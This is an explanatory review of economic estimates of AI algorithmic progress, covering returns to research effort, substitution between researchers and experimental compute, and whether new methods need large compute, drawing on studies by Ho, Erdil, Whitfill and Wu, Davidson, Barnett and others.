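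In 2024, Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of algorithmic progress was constant by letting it change once, at the start of a chosen year. When they put the change in 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, the estimated rate was much higher afterwards. Putting it in other years from 2016 to 2020 made little difference. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but warned that their data could easily miss a smaller one.

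The 2025 study found a possible break in April 2024, when growth in the leading models' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. However, on artificial data with no acceleration, its method still reported one 38% of the time on average. Compute also raises scores, so faster growth need not come from better algorithms.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers a different explanation for the smooth trend in measured algorithmic progress. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so measured efficiency relative to the LSTM keeps rising as long as developers increase compute, even in years without new algorithms. Progress measured relative to the Transformer would be zero in those years. A steady trend can therefore reflect steady growth in compute, while the ideas behind it may have come in a few jumps.

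### What the uncertainty does to the production function

Because the return to research, *r*, is proportional to the growth rate of efficiency, an error in that rate causes the same percentage error in *r*. If research effort triples every year, *r* is 1 when efficiency also triples each year and 2.1 when it grows tenfold. Ho's range of 2-fold to 50-fold growth a year gives an *r* between 0.6 and 3.6. To double efficiency, research effort must triple at the low end of this range but rise by only about 20% at the high end. Better data on researchers and experimental compute would not narrow the range.

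Assuming a smooth trend also makes it harder to separate λ from φ, because that requires data on how progress responds to changes in the growth of effort. A single average rate for ten years doesn't capture such responses, even if they occurred.

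## What return has AI research given on its growing inputs?

The calculations so far have assumed that research effort triples every year. That figure comes from public estimates of how quickly AI companies have added staff and chips.

### Staff, chips and experiments

Cunningham and colleagues collect most of the available estimates. In two of them, staff at leading AI companies grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year. One covers 2023 to 2025, and the other covers only OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. Both count all employees, not just researchers, so hiring salespeople would look like growth in research staff.

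The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Cunningham and colleagues use this figure as the growth rate of experimental compute because nobody publishes a yearly series for experiments alone. The total also includes chips that serve customers, so experimental compute grows more slowly than the total if customers use a rising share.

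OpenAI used 90% of its research compute for experiments, including every training run that did not directly shape a released product. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios that Denain and Wu published in March 2026 for Chinese companies and that Morrison and colleagues found for OLMo 3, a family of openly released language models.

These are shares of compute, but a production function needs shares of spending. The best available estimate is that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing large models. There is no such estimate for research inference. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but outsiders don't know how large that share is.

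### Why spending shares can stand in for elasticities

Staff and chips are measured in different units, so combining their growth into one rate for research effort requires weights. The right weight for each input is its elasticity. Nobody can observe elasticities directly, but economists can infer them from a company's budget if the company does its research at the lowest possible cost.

Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million a year on researchers and $200 million on compute. If the last dollar spent on compute brought more progress than the last dollar spent on salaries, the laboratory could make the same progress for less money by shifting its budget toward compute. The shift would make additional compute less useful and additional staff more useful, until the last dollar bought the same gain either way. If the budget is already balanced in this way, 1% more compute costs $2 million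 and 1% more staff costs $1 million, so the compute adds twice as much to research effort as the staff. If 1% more of both raises effort by 1%, the elasticity is two-thirds for compute and one-third for labor, the same as their shares of spending.

The assumption that 1% more of everything gives 1% more effort costs nothing, because λ already accounts for any loss from crowding. The growth rate of research effort is then a weighted average:

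growth rate of F = (labor's share × growth rate of L) + (compute's share × growth rate of K)

If staff grows 2.5 times a year with a one-third share, and experimental compute grows 3.3 times a year with a two-thirds share, research effort grows 3.0 times a year. Including inference compute used for research would add a third term.

The argument weakens if the company can't choose its inputs freely. If it can't buy as many chips as it wants at the market price, it would gain more from another dollar of compute than from another dollar of salary, so compute's share of spending would understate compute's elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the shares still show what the company believes about the value of each input. That reply works better when the company misjudges the value of its inputs than when it can't buy enough chips.

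An economist could also estimate input growth without weighting each input, by subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending. But no public series tracks this spending over time, and no standard price index fits, because the price of compute falls quickly while wages do not.

### A return of about 1

Cunningham and colleagues combine the input estimates with the 2024 finding by Ho and colleagues that algorithmic efficiency triples every year:

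r = growth rate of A / growth rate of F ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

They treat staff and experimental compute as both growing about threefold, so the weighted average also grows about threefold, whatever the weights are. They therefore don't need the spending shares, which they don't know.

If staff only doubles each year while experimental compute grows 3.3 times, the estimate of *r* depends on labor's share of spending. It is 1.07 if labor is a third of spending and about 1.4 if labor is 80%, the share that Douglas and Verstyuk took from research organizations in general. This difference is small compared with the range of 0.6 to 3.6 that comes from uncertainty about efficiency, so better measurement of algorithmic efficiency would narrow the estimate more than better accounting of inputs.

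The two growth rates also cover different years. The efficiency estimate uses models from 2012 to 2023, while the staff estimates begin in 2022. If staff and experimental compute grew more slowly in the 2010s, the measured gains took less effort than these rates imply, and the true *r* is above 1.

Data from language-model companies also leave out research done elsewhere. The Transformer, for example, relies on residual connections, a way of passing signals around a network's layers that became standard through work on computer vision. Universities have probably added staff and chips more slowly than companies, so including them would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of *r*. But including all of computer vision would add many papers that never helped a language model.

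Counting the recent growth of AI coding assistants would instead lower the measured *r*. If inference for research made up 5% of spending and its compute grew 100-fold every six months, total effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold. Unless efficiency also grew faster, *r* would fall to about 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues leave this input out because its share was probably small when the efficiency estimate was made. They also warn that dividing growth rates no longer works as a way to estimate *r* if AI assistance pushes research away from steady growth.

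Estimates of *r* also depend on whether experimental compute is measured in chips alone or adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that better algorithms have reduced the compute each experiment needs, which could let progress continue even on a fixed stock of chips. If the compute needed falls in proportion to each gain in efficiency, a laboratory whose chips and efficiency both triple in a year can run nine times as many experiments. With compute at two-thirds of spending, effort then grows 6.2-fold a year and *r* is 0.6. If only chips are counted, *r* is 1 and φ includes the benefit of experiments needing less compute. Both measures fit the same history and give the same forecast, but combining *r* from one with inputs from the other gives a wrong answer.

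### Estimates from chess and other software

Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for several kinds of software, and their best data come from the chess program Stockfish. Its developers test each proposed change on a shared network of computers before accepting it, which leaves a daily record of how many tests they ran. Erdil and colleagues used these tests as the research input and counted a gain of 100 points on the Elo scale, chess's usual rating system, as a doubling of efficiency.

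The exponents that best fit about 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength, meaning those that make the measurements most probable, are a λ of 0.39 and a φ of 0.52. They give an *r* of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the growth rates instead, 55% by 23%, gives 2.4, almost three times as high. The division would have been accurate if growth had been steady or λ had been large, but neither was true of Stockfish.

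Erdil and colleagues also checked whether testing helped to explain progress. They fitted two models to the first 80% of the data, one with tests as an input and one without, and compared how well each predicted the rest. The model with tests gave the later data a probability about 16 times as high, which is a modest advantage. The comparison also depended on where they split the data. They chose a split that put the 2020 jump in the first part, because otherwise both models would have given large jumps almost no probability.

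For each of four other fields, they had only one average growth rate of efficiency. They measured effort by the number of distinct authors publishing in the field and used Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. Their starting range for *r* was wide, from about 0.03 to 37.

| Field | Research input | Return to research (r) | Range | Growth rates divided |
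|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.5 |
| SAT solvers | Authors | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.2 |
| US productivity | Researchers | 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.27 |

The ranges for chess and US productivity extend two standard errors on each side of the estimate, and the others are 90% intervals. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and it is more efficient when it needs fewer trials. Linear programming finds the best plan under constraints such as a fixed budget, and SAT solvers check whether a logical formula can be true.

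The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues had no direct measurement of how fast efficiency grew, so they relied on a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. They assumed that efficiency doubled every two years because hardware did under Moore's law.

Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight because the chess data are the best. The middle estimates for the other four fields are all above 1, though only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. Epoch AI also cautions that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. In that case, a study that counts only authors as research input credits them with gains that partly came from more compute.

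### Comparing papers from the same year

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, included compute as an input and did not rely on trends over time. They collected computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021 for two standard tasks, classifying images in the ImageNet collection and locating objects in the COCO collection. For each model, they measured its improvement over the earlier models that papers of the time used for comparison. They then tested whether papers with more compute or stronger teams made larger improvements than other papers from the same year. Papers from one year could all build on the same published knowledge, so this comparison removes the effect of knowledge growing over time.

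To rate the teams, they trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine learning papers. The network combined facts about a paper's authors, such as their earlier publications and their universities' funding, into the single number that best predicted the paper's citations and the prestige of its journal or conference. This number predicted these outcomes four to five times as well as the usual measures, such as earlier citations.

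With both tasks combined, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% more progress, and 1% more of the team measure with 0.28% to 0.30% more. Dividing the compute elasticity by the sum of the two elasticities gives the share of spending that a cost-minimizing laboratory would put into compute. Across tasks and versions of the model, this share ranged from 29% to 44%. In American university research in science and engineering, equipment and software account for about 3% to 20% of spending, depending on the field. Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that AI research depends unusually heavily on capital. This matters for growth because a laboratory can buy more chips much faster than a country can train more scientists.

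Dropping a few papers at random, or grouping papers into periods of 6 or 18 months instead of a year, barely changed the combined estimates. The results for object detection are weaker because they rest on only 40 models and neither elasticity is statistically significant with 18-month periods.

A more basic problem is that these data measure the compute used for the published model. A team that trains a larger version of an existing design gets better accuracy without inventing anything. The estimate therefore mixes the benefit of scaling with that of experiments, and probably overstates how much compute helps researchers find better algorithms.

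Even so, the result shows how much the earlier vision estimate depends on leaving out compute. The *r* of about 1.4 in the table implies that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that the compute used for milestone models doubled about every six months. If experimental compute grew as fast and had a weight of 36%, research effort in vision grew 2.5-fold a year, and *r* falls to about 1.0.

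### Inputs and progress that rose together

Most of these estimates compare series that rose at the same time, so they don't establish what caused the gains. Suppose efficiency would have tripled every year regardless of what the companies did, and investors responded by tripling the companies' budgets every year. Dividing the growth rates would still give an *r* of 1, as it would if research effort had produced every gain. This is plausible because investors, rather than customers, have paid for much of the AI companies' spending, and investors respond to progress.

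Economists usually address this problem with an instrument, a factor that affects progress only by changing the research input. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for chess and found none they trusted more than the assumption that effort does not respond to progress. The estimate overstates the effect of volunteers' work if they join when progress is easy, and understates it if they work more when progress stalls.

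Data on the American economy show how weak the evidence can be even with a long record. Erdil and colleagues examined the productivity and researcher numbers that Bloom and colleagues had compiled for 1948 to 2014. The logarithms of the two series have a correlation of 0.974. For estimating λ and φ separately, a correlation this high shrinks the useful sample:

67 years × (1 − 0.974²) ≈ 3 years

They could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). They concluded that anyone who believes more researchers raised American productivity must do so for reasons outside these data.

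The record for AI is even shorter. Determining the three unknowns in the Jones equation (θ, λ and φ) requires growth rates from at least three periods, but most AI studies report only one average rate for each series. In the computer vision estimate, the 90% interval for *r* is 0.8 to 2.4, but the interval for λ is 0.3 to 6, and φ could lie anywhere from about −3 to 0.8.

### Replies, and data that would help

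Economists who use these estimates can reply that forecasters need only *r* if they expect inputs to keep growing at the same pace, and that two steadily growing series are enough to estimate *r* well. Cunningham and colleagues add that algorithmic progress has been steady enough to make this a reasonable benchmark.

The objection that inputs might not matter at all is harder to answer. Few people believe AI companies would have found the same algorithms without running experiments, but that does not establish how much each additional experiment helps. The chess result is the best statistical evidence that inputs matter. However, developers run tests to evaluate proposed changes, so a burst of good ideas would produce both more tests and faster progress. The comparison of vision papers avoids the shared trend, but strong teams may also attract more compute, and no measure of team quality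 is perfect.

The most convincing evidence would come from changes in inputs that were unrelated to how promising the research was. Besiroglu and colleagues cite the United Kingdom's construction of a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-rays, after which scientists nearby published more than British scientists elsewhere. American limits on exporting advanced chips to China could offer a similar comparison for AI, because they restricted some developers' compute for political reasons. But developers who are short of compute may also look for different algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues note that academic laboratories already tend to work on methods that suit small training runs. A drop in compute could therefore change the direction of research as well as its speed, and a single efficiency figure would not separate the two effects.

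Companies could also create the variation themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute, or varying the amount of AI labor, which would be cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

The answer for doubling both inputs would be especially useful because it gives λ. If doubling both made progress 1.4 times as fast, λ would be about 0.5. Combined with an *r* of 1 from the growth rates, this would put φ at 0.5, the middle case in the earlier table of frozen effort. But one company's managers can't see how much work would overlap if every company doubled its research at once, so λ for the whole industry is probably lower than they would report. For the same *r*, a lower λ means a higher φ and a slower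 decline after a freeze.

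## Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

A weighted average of staff growth and compute growth describes research effort well when the two grow at similar rates. It works poorly if a company's staff grows tenfold while its chips stay the same, because each researcher then has less compute to test ideas. The value of the added staff depends on how easily researchers can substitute for compute in AI research.

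### The elasticity of substitution

Economists usually describe this with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For AI research, it combines experimental compute, *K*, and research labor, *L*, into research effort, *F*:

F = (γ · K^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far a company shifts its mix of inputs when their relative price changes. If σ is 2 and compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, a company that minimizes its costs uses 2% more compute per researcher. Some authors quote ρ (rho) instead, which is negative whenever σ is below 1.

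Suppose compute and labor have equal weights and both start at 1, so effort also starts at 1. Labor then grows tenfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and effort rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. Adding more labor shrinks the second term in the denominator toward zero, but the first term stays at 0.5, so effort stays below 2. The table gives results for other values of σ.

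| σ | Effort with 10 times the labor | With 100 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | about 30 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | none |

When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements and the fixed input limits output. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the one Douglas and Verstyuk used, with a constant exponent on each input.

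The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, as the spending data suggest, the ceiling at a σ of 0.5 is 1.5 instead of 2. These ceilings apply to effort, so progress speeds up by less if λ is below 1.

### Estimating σ from four companies

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of inputs that produces the research it wants. The CES function then implies a simple relation between quantities and prices:

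ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Here *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of a unit of compute. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, a company with a σ of 1 uses ten times as much compute per employee, while a company with a σ near 0 uses about the same amount per employee as before.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, one per company per year. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include all staff. Wages come from financial statements where available, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu measured the price of compute by the rental price of the chips each company was probably using that year. They allowed for permanent differences between companies, so the estimate comes from changes within each company over time.

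The estimated σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had increased their compute per employee by proportionally more than the relative price had changed. Compute and labor therefore look like strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated a second version, because a test on a tiny model may reveal little about how a method works in a very large one. Its inputs are labor and the number of near-frontier experiments the company could run with its research compute. A near-frontier experiment is a run close in size to the company's largest model, so as that model grows, the same compute supports fewer of them. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which experiments and labor are perfect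 complements.

### Why the two versions disagree

A simplified example shows how the same purchases can produce both results. Suppose the price of a FLOP falls tenfold relative to wages, while the size of training runs and research compute per employee both grow 100-fold. In the compute version, the company responded to a tenfold price drop by using 100 times as much compute per employee, so σ is 2. But a near-frontier experiment now uses 100 times as many FLOPs at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company still runs as many of these experiments per employee as before, despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

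Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates on different samples and with different methods. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Sample or method | σ, compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
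| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but in one row, which calculates compute prices differently, σ in the compute version falls to 0.89, which indicates complements. In the sample from 2020 onward, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1. The estimates for near-frontier experiments vary less, but that is because of how the data were built.

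### The one-third assumption

Companies rarely publish their research compute. The technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent one-third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to all four companies in every year, using training compute from Epoch AI's list of notable models.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs in the same year, compared with a third as much in the other figure. The two figures probably define training differently, but Epoch AI's ratio is the closer match because the study uses the training compute of known models.

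An error in the ratio affects the estimate of σ only if the size of the error changes over time. In the simplified example, if research compute per employee had grown only 30-fold while training runs grew 100-fold, the compute version would give a σ of about 1.5 and the experiments version about 0.5, so much of the disagreement would disappear.

The assumption is a bigger problem for the experiments version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year, so the input whose effect the study is meant to measure never changes. The equation also controls for training compute, which cancels the compute on the other side and leaves only headcount. The estimate of −0.10 therefore shows only that, for a given amount of training compute, companies did not employ fewer people when wages were high relative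 to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio of research compute to training compute has changed a lot.

They also give a reason to doubt the compute version. Adding training compute to a correct equation should not change σ. This test is weak here because training compute is research compute multiplied by a constant, so adding it would probably change the estimate even if the compute version were right.

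Taken literally, the experiments version also conflicts with past algorithmic progress. If the number of experiments stays constant and σ is near 0, research effort cannot grow, however many people the companies hire. Yet efficiency has grown several-fold a year. Constant effort could sustain that growth only if φ were at least 1, and most evidence from other fields suggests φ is below 1. So either σ is not near 0, or the number of useful experiments did grow, perhaps because researchers learned to draw conclusions from smaller runs. The study treats that ability as constant.

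### What researchers at AI companies expect

Researchers who run these experiments can judge the bottleneck from experience. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast as a person, a 900-fold increase in cognitive labor. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent pace, and the company would have additional compute to run the copies.

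Most of the five said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. The five expected the copies to help by choosing better experiments, stopping unpromising runs early and removing bugs, but disagreed widely about how much. Their estimates of the gain ranged from 5% to a factor of 5 for eliminating bugs, and from 5% to a factor of 10 for running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible.

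The interviewers also asked how long the copies would take to make a given number of years of normal progress. The speedup is that number of years divided by the answer.

| Researcher | Speedup over 3 to 5 years of normal progress | Speedup over 10 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 over 10 years, 3 over 30 |
| 2 | 3.3 | not given |
| 3 | not given | 20 over 60 years |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
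| 5 | 3 | 5 to 10 |

All of these are far below 900, so all five researchers expected steep limits on what labor alone can do. They disagreed about how the speedup would change over time. Researcher 4 expected a burst of progress that slows down, which would happen if the copies used up the gains that need little compute. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speedup to grow.

We can roughly translate these answers into values of σ. With equal weights and a λ of 1, a 900-fold rise in labor makes progress 30 times as fast if σ is 1. A speedup of 20 corresponds to a σ of about 0.93, and a speedup of 3 to about 0.6. So even the most optimistic of the five answers is consistent with compute and labor being complements. But the translation depends on λ. If λ is 0.5, a σ of 1 gives a speedup of only 5.5, and a speedup of 20 would require strong substitutes. An outsider can't tell whether a researcher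 who expects small gains is thinking of scarce compute or of 900 times as many workers getting in each other's way.

The sample is also small, at five people. Forethought found them through its professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

### The argument from manufacturing

Without good data from AI, Epoch AI cited an estimate by Oberfield and Raval (2014) that σ between labor and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, and argued that a similar value in AI research would soon stop an acceleration driven by software alone. Davidson (2025) reconstructed the calculation in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* With equal weights and σ at about 0.7, progress could never be more than about 6 times as fast as today, however many AI researchers a company ran. Other economic estimates of σ run from about 0.45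 to 0.87, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

Davidson gives several reasons to think σ is higher in AI research. Most estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could raise it by many orders of magnitude. They also tend to measure what happens within a year or so, before a factory can reorganize. Jones suggested in 2003 that σ is below 1 in the short run but rises to 1 over time, as companies invent production methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could adapt their methods this way in days or weeks.

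Another difference is that economists measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was 6 times as fast. This supports the view that talent is scarce, but it does not show that talent can replace compute indefinitely. If σ is below 1, better researchers face the same limit on progress as additional ones.

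Davidson relies most on the maximum speedup that unlimited skilled labor could produce. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with such labor, he finds a maximum below 10× implausible and one below 30× somewhat implausible. He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This estimate is a judgment, not a measurement, and he describes the post as quickly written.

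The interviews do not clearly support Davidson. At a σ of 0.83, 900 times the labor gives a speedup of about 10 if λ is 1, and four of the five researchers expected 10 or less. Davidson also says that values of σ within his range give similar results until labor has grown about 100,000-fold, but the results already differ at 1,000 times the labor, where effort rises about 10-fold at a σ of 0.83 and 32-fold at a σ of 1.

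He estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software-driven acceleration despite compute bottlenecks, meaning that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### Eight orders of magnitude

One reply to Davidson's post argues from history that σ cannot be as low as in manufacturing. Since AlexNet in 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and the labor devoted to leading AI research by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, labor would now be so scarce relative to compute that more chips would be almost useless. Companies would also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it became cheaper.

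The CES function shows how strong this argument is. If compute and labor were equally important in 2012 and ρ is −0.4, Davidson's figure for manufacturing, then after such uneven growth, 1% more compute would add only 0.01% to 0.025% to research effort. A company that minimized its costs would spend 1% to 2.5% of its research budget on compute, far less than companies actually spend. Assuming instead that the two inputs are equally important today would imply that labor was almost worthless in 2012, yet a handful of researchers made a large difference then.

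Davidson accepts this objection to the compute version but not to the version that uses near-frontier experiments. The number of these experiments a company can run has not grown by eight orders of magnitude. He guesses, without much confidence, that it has fallen, because companies have scaled up their largest training runs faster than their total compute. He also guesses that labor has grown about tenfold over the past decade, after adjusting for quality and duplicated work. If the number of experiments stayed constant and ρ were still −0.4, experiments would then account for about 70% of a cost-minimizing budget. This is close to the two-thirds share of compute and other non-labor inputs in the spending data.

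A σ near manufacturing's 0.7 is therefore compatible with how companies spend their money, provided useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Davidson doubts that they do. He argues that if near-frontier experiments had become scarcer and were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and he sees no sign that it did. Growth in labor could have offset only part of the shortage. At a ρ of −0.4, a tenfold rise in labor with constant experiments raises effort about 2.5-fold. For that increase to have tripled efficiency every year of the decade, the return to research would have to be about 12, far above any of the estimates for software.

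Forecasters still have to choose a value for σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a baseline of 0.61, the value in *GATE*, and a range from 0 to 0.83. Similar models use values between 0.5 and 0.67, which draw on estimates of how capital replaces labor in the wider economy. But in Tadepalli's model, σ describes how easily one research task replaces another, and therefore how well AI researchers replace human ones. Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute and states that the model cannot show whether a shortage of it would prevent an acceleration. Learning the true σ would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty in the forecast, but that figure does not cover whether experiments are the bottleneck.

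### Experiments that could measure σ

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings on substitution between researchers and compute inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu had already described plans for randomized trials in their own paper. Cunningham and colleagues propose a survey of research managers that can show whether σ, the elasticity of substitution, is above or below 1. In the CES function, σ is 1 when the speedup from doubling researchers, multiplied by the speedup from doubling compute, equals the speedup from doubling both. A smaller product means σ is below 1 and the two inputs are complements, while a larger product means σ is above 1 and they are substitutes.

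However, managers would have to answer very precisely. With equal weights and a λ of 0.5, doubling the researchers makes progress 1.15 times as fast if σ is 0.5, 1.19 times if σ is 1, and 1.21 times if σ is 2.58. Few managers could tell these apart. The differences are larger with ten times the researchers (1.3, 1.8 and 2.1 times as fast), but few managers have seen their staff grow tenfold while compute stayed the same.

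A company could test changes of that size in randomized trials by giving some teams ten times as many AI agents as others, or more compute, and comparing how much each team improved training efficiency. The results would apply to human researchers only to the extent that AI agents do the same work. A short trial might also find a lower σ than a long one, because teams need time to find research methods that suit a new mix of inputs.

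A single trial would not show whether compute or near-frontier experiments is the right input. At any one time, all the teams in a company work toward the same largest model, so twice the compute always allows twice as many near-frontier experiments. The company would have to repeat the trial after its largest model had grown. After adjusting for ideas getting harder to find, teams with the same compute and labor as before should make about as much progress if compute is the right input, and less if near-frontier experiments are.

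## Do new algorithms need large compute to be found or to pay off?

If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest models, a shortage of compute holds back research however many researchers there are. Whether experiments must be that large depends partly on the algorithms. Researchers may need a lot of compute to find an algorithm and show that it works, and developers may need a lot of compute to get much benefit from it.

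An algorithm can be found with little compute and still need large compute to deliver its full benefit. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017 using models that were all trained on one machine with eight chips. But the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM seems to be far larger in today's training runs than in runs that small.

### The compute behind 36 published methods

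Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers use to develop new algorithms. He listed 36 pretraining methods that went into two open language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their direct predecessors. For each method, he added up the FLOPs of all the experiments reported in the original paper and recorded the capacity of the hardware used, in operations per second.

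A method can need powerful hardware but few FLOPs. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs, or five and a half days at full speed on a machine capable of 85 trillion operations per second. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common choice for training AI models, could do the same work in under an hour and a half. ZeRO, a way to spread a model's memory across many chips, took negligible FLOPs because a few training steps are enough to test such a method. But those steps ran on hardware almost 600 times as powerful as the Transformer machine. Nine of the 36 methods took negligible FLOPs.

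Among the other methods, the FLOPs used grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4) and hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

The training compute of notable AI models grew about 4.1-fold a year, faster than the compute used in the experiments behind a typical new method, so those experiments have been shrinking relative to the largest models. If researchers could learn only from near-frontier experiments, the two would have grown at similar rates. But Barnett counted the compute in the paper that introduced each method. Developers often use much more compute later to confirm that a method still works at scale, and his data omit most of that work.

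Barnett then calculated which methods would have been possible under a cap on compute. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out about half, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American limits on chip exports are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough hardware. He expects this to change if the trends continue. By 2028, the median method would take about 1,000 H100 chips, and methods that need substantial FLOPs would take about 10^24, which is 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train leading models in 2025.

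### What the list leaves out

Barnett's list contains only published methods that Meta or DeepSeek then adopted. A laboratory that tries ten ideas to find a good one uses compute on all ten, but his estimate includes only the experiments reported for the one that worked. His caps therefore test only how much compute a single successful project needs. A capped laboratory might be able to develop any one of half the methods on the list and still make slower progress, because it has to try its ideas one after another.

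Methods that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep secret are also missing, and these companies often work at the largest scales. No list can include ideas that nobody found because nobody had enough compute. All of these gaps make compute look less necessary than it is.

The figures are also biased in the other direction, because the researchers on the list had little reason to save compute. Under a cap, they could have tested smaller models, stopped unpromising runs early or kept their chips running for longer. Barnett points out that his figures are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed. Methods developed on more powerful hardware also tended to use more FLOPs, which would happen if researchers simply use whatever they have.

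A count of methods also weights them all equally, although some matter far more than others. If a compute cap had ruled out half the methods but not the Transformer, developers would have kept much more than half of the gains.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measured how the gain from a method changes with the size of the training run. They trained series of small Transformers and LSTMs, with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss that each design reached with a given amount of compute, *C*:

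Transformer: loss − 1.9 = a / C^0.093

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = b / C^0.067

Here *a* and *b* are constants, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not completely predictable. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. If the Transformer's compute increases tenfold, the LSTM's must increase by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to match its loss. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was about 8-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one.

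A Transformer with all the later improvements tested had an exponent of 0.093, almost the same as the 0.089 of one without them. Newer activation functions, ways of encoding word positions and similar changes therefore gave about the same small gain at every size.

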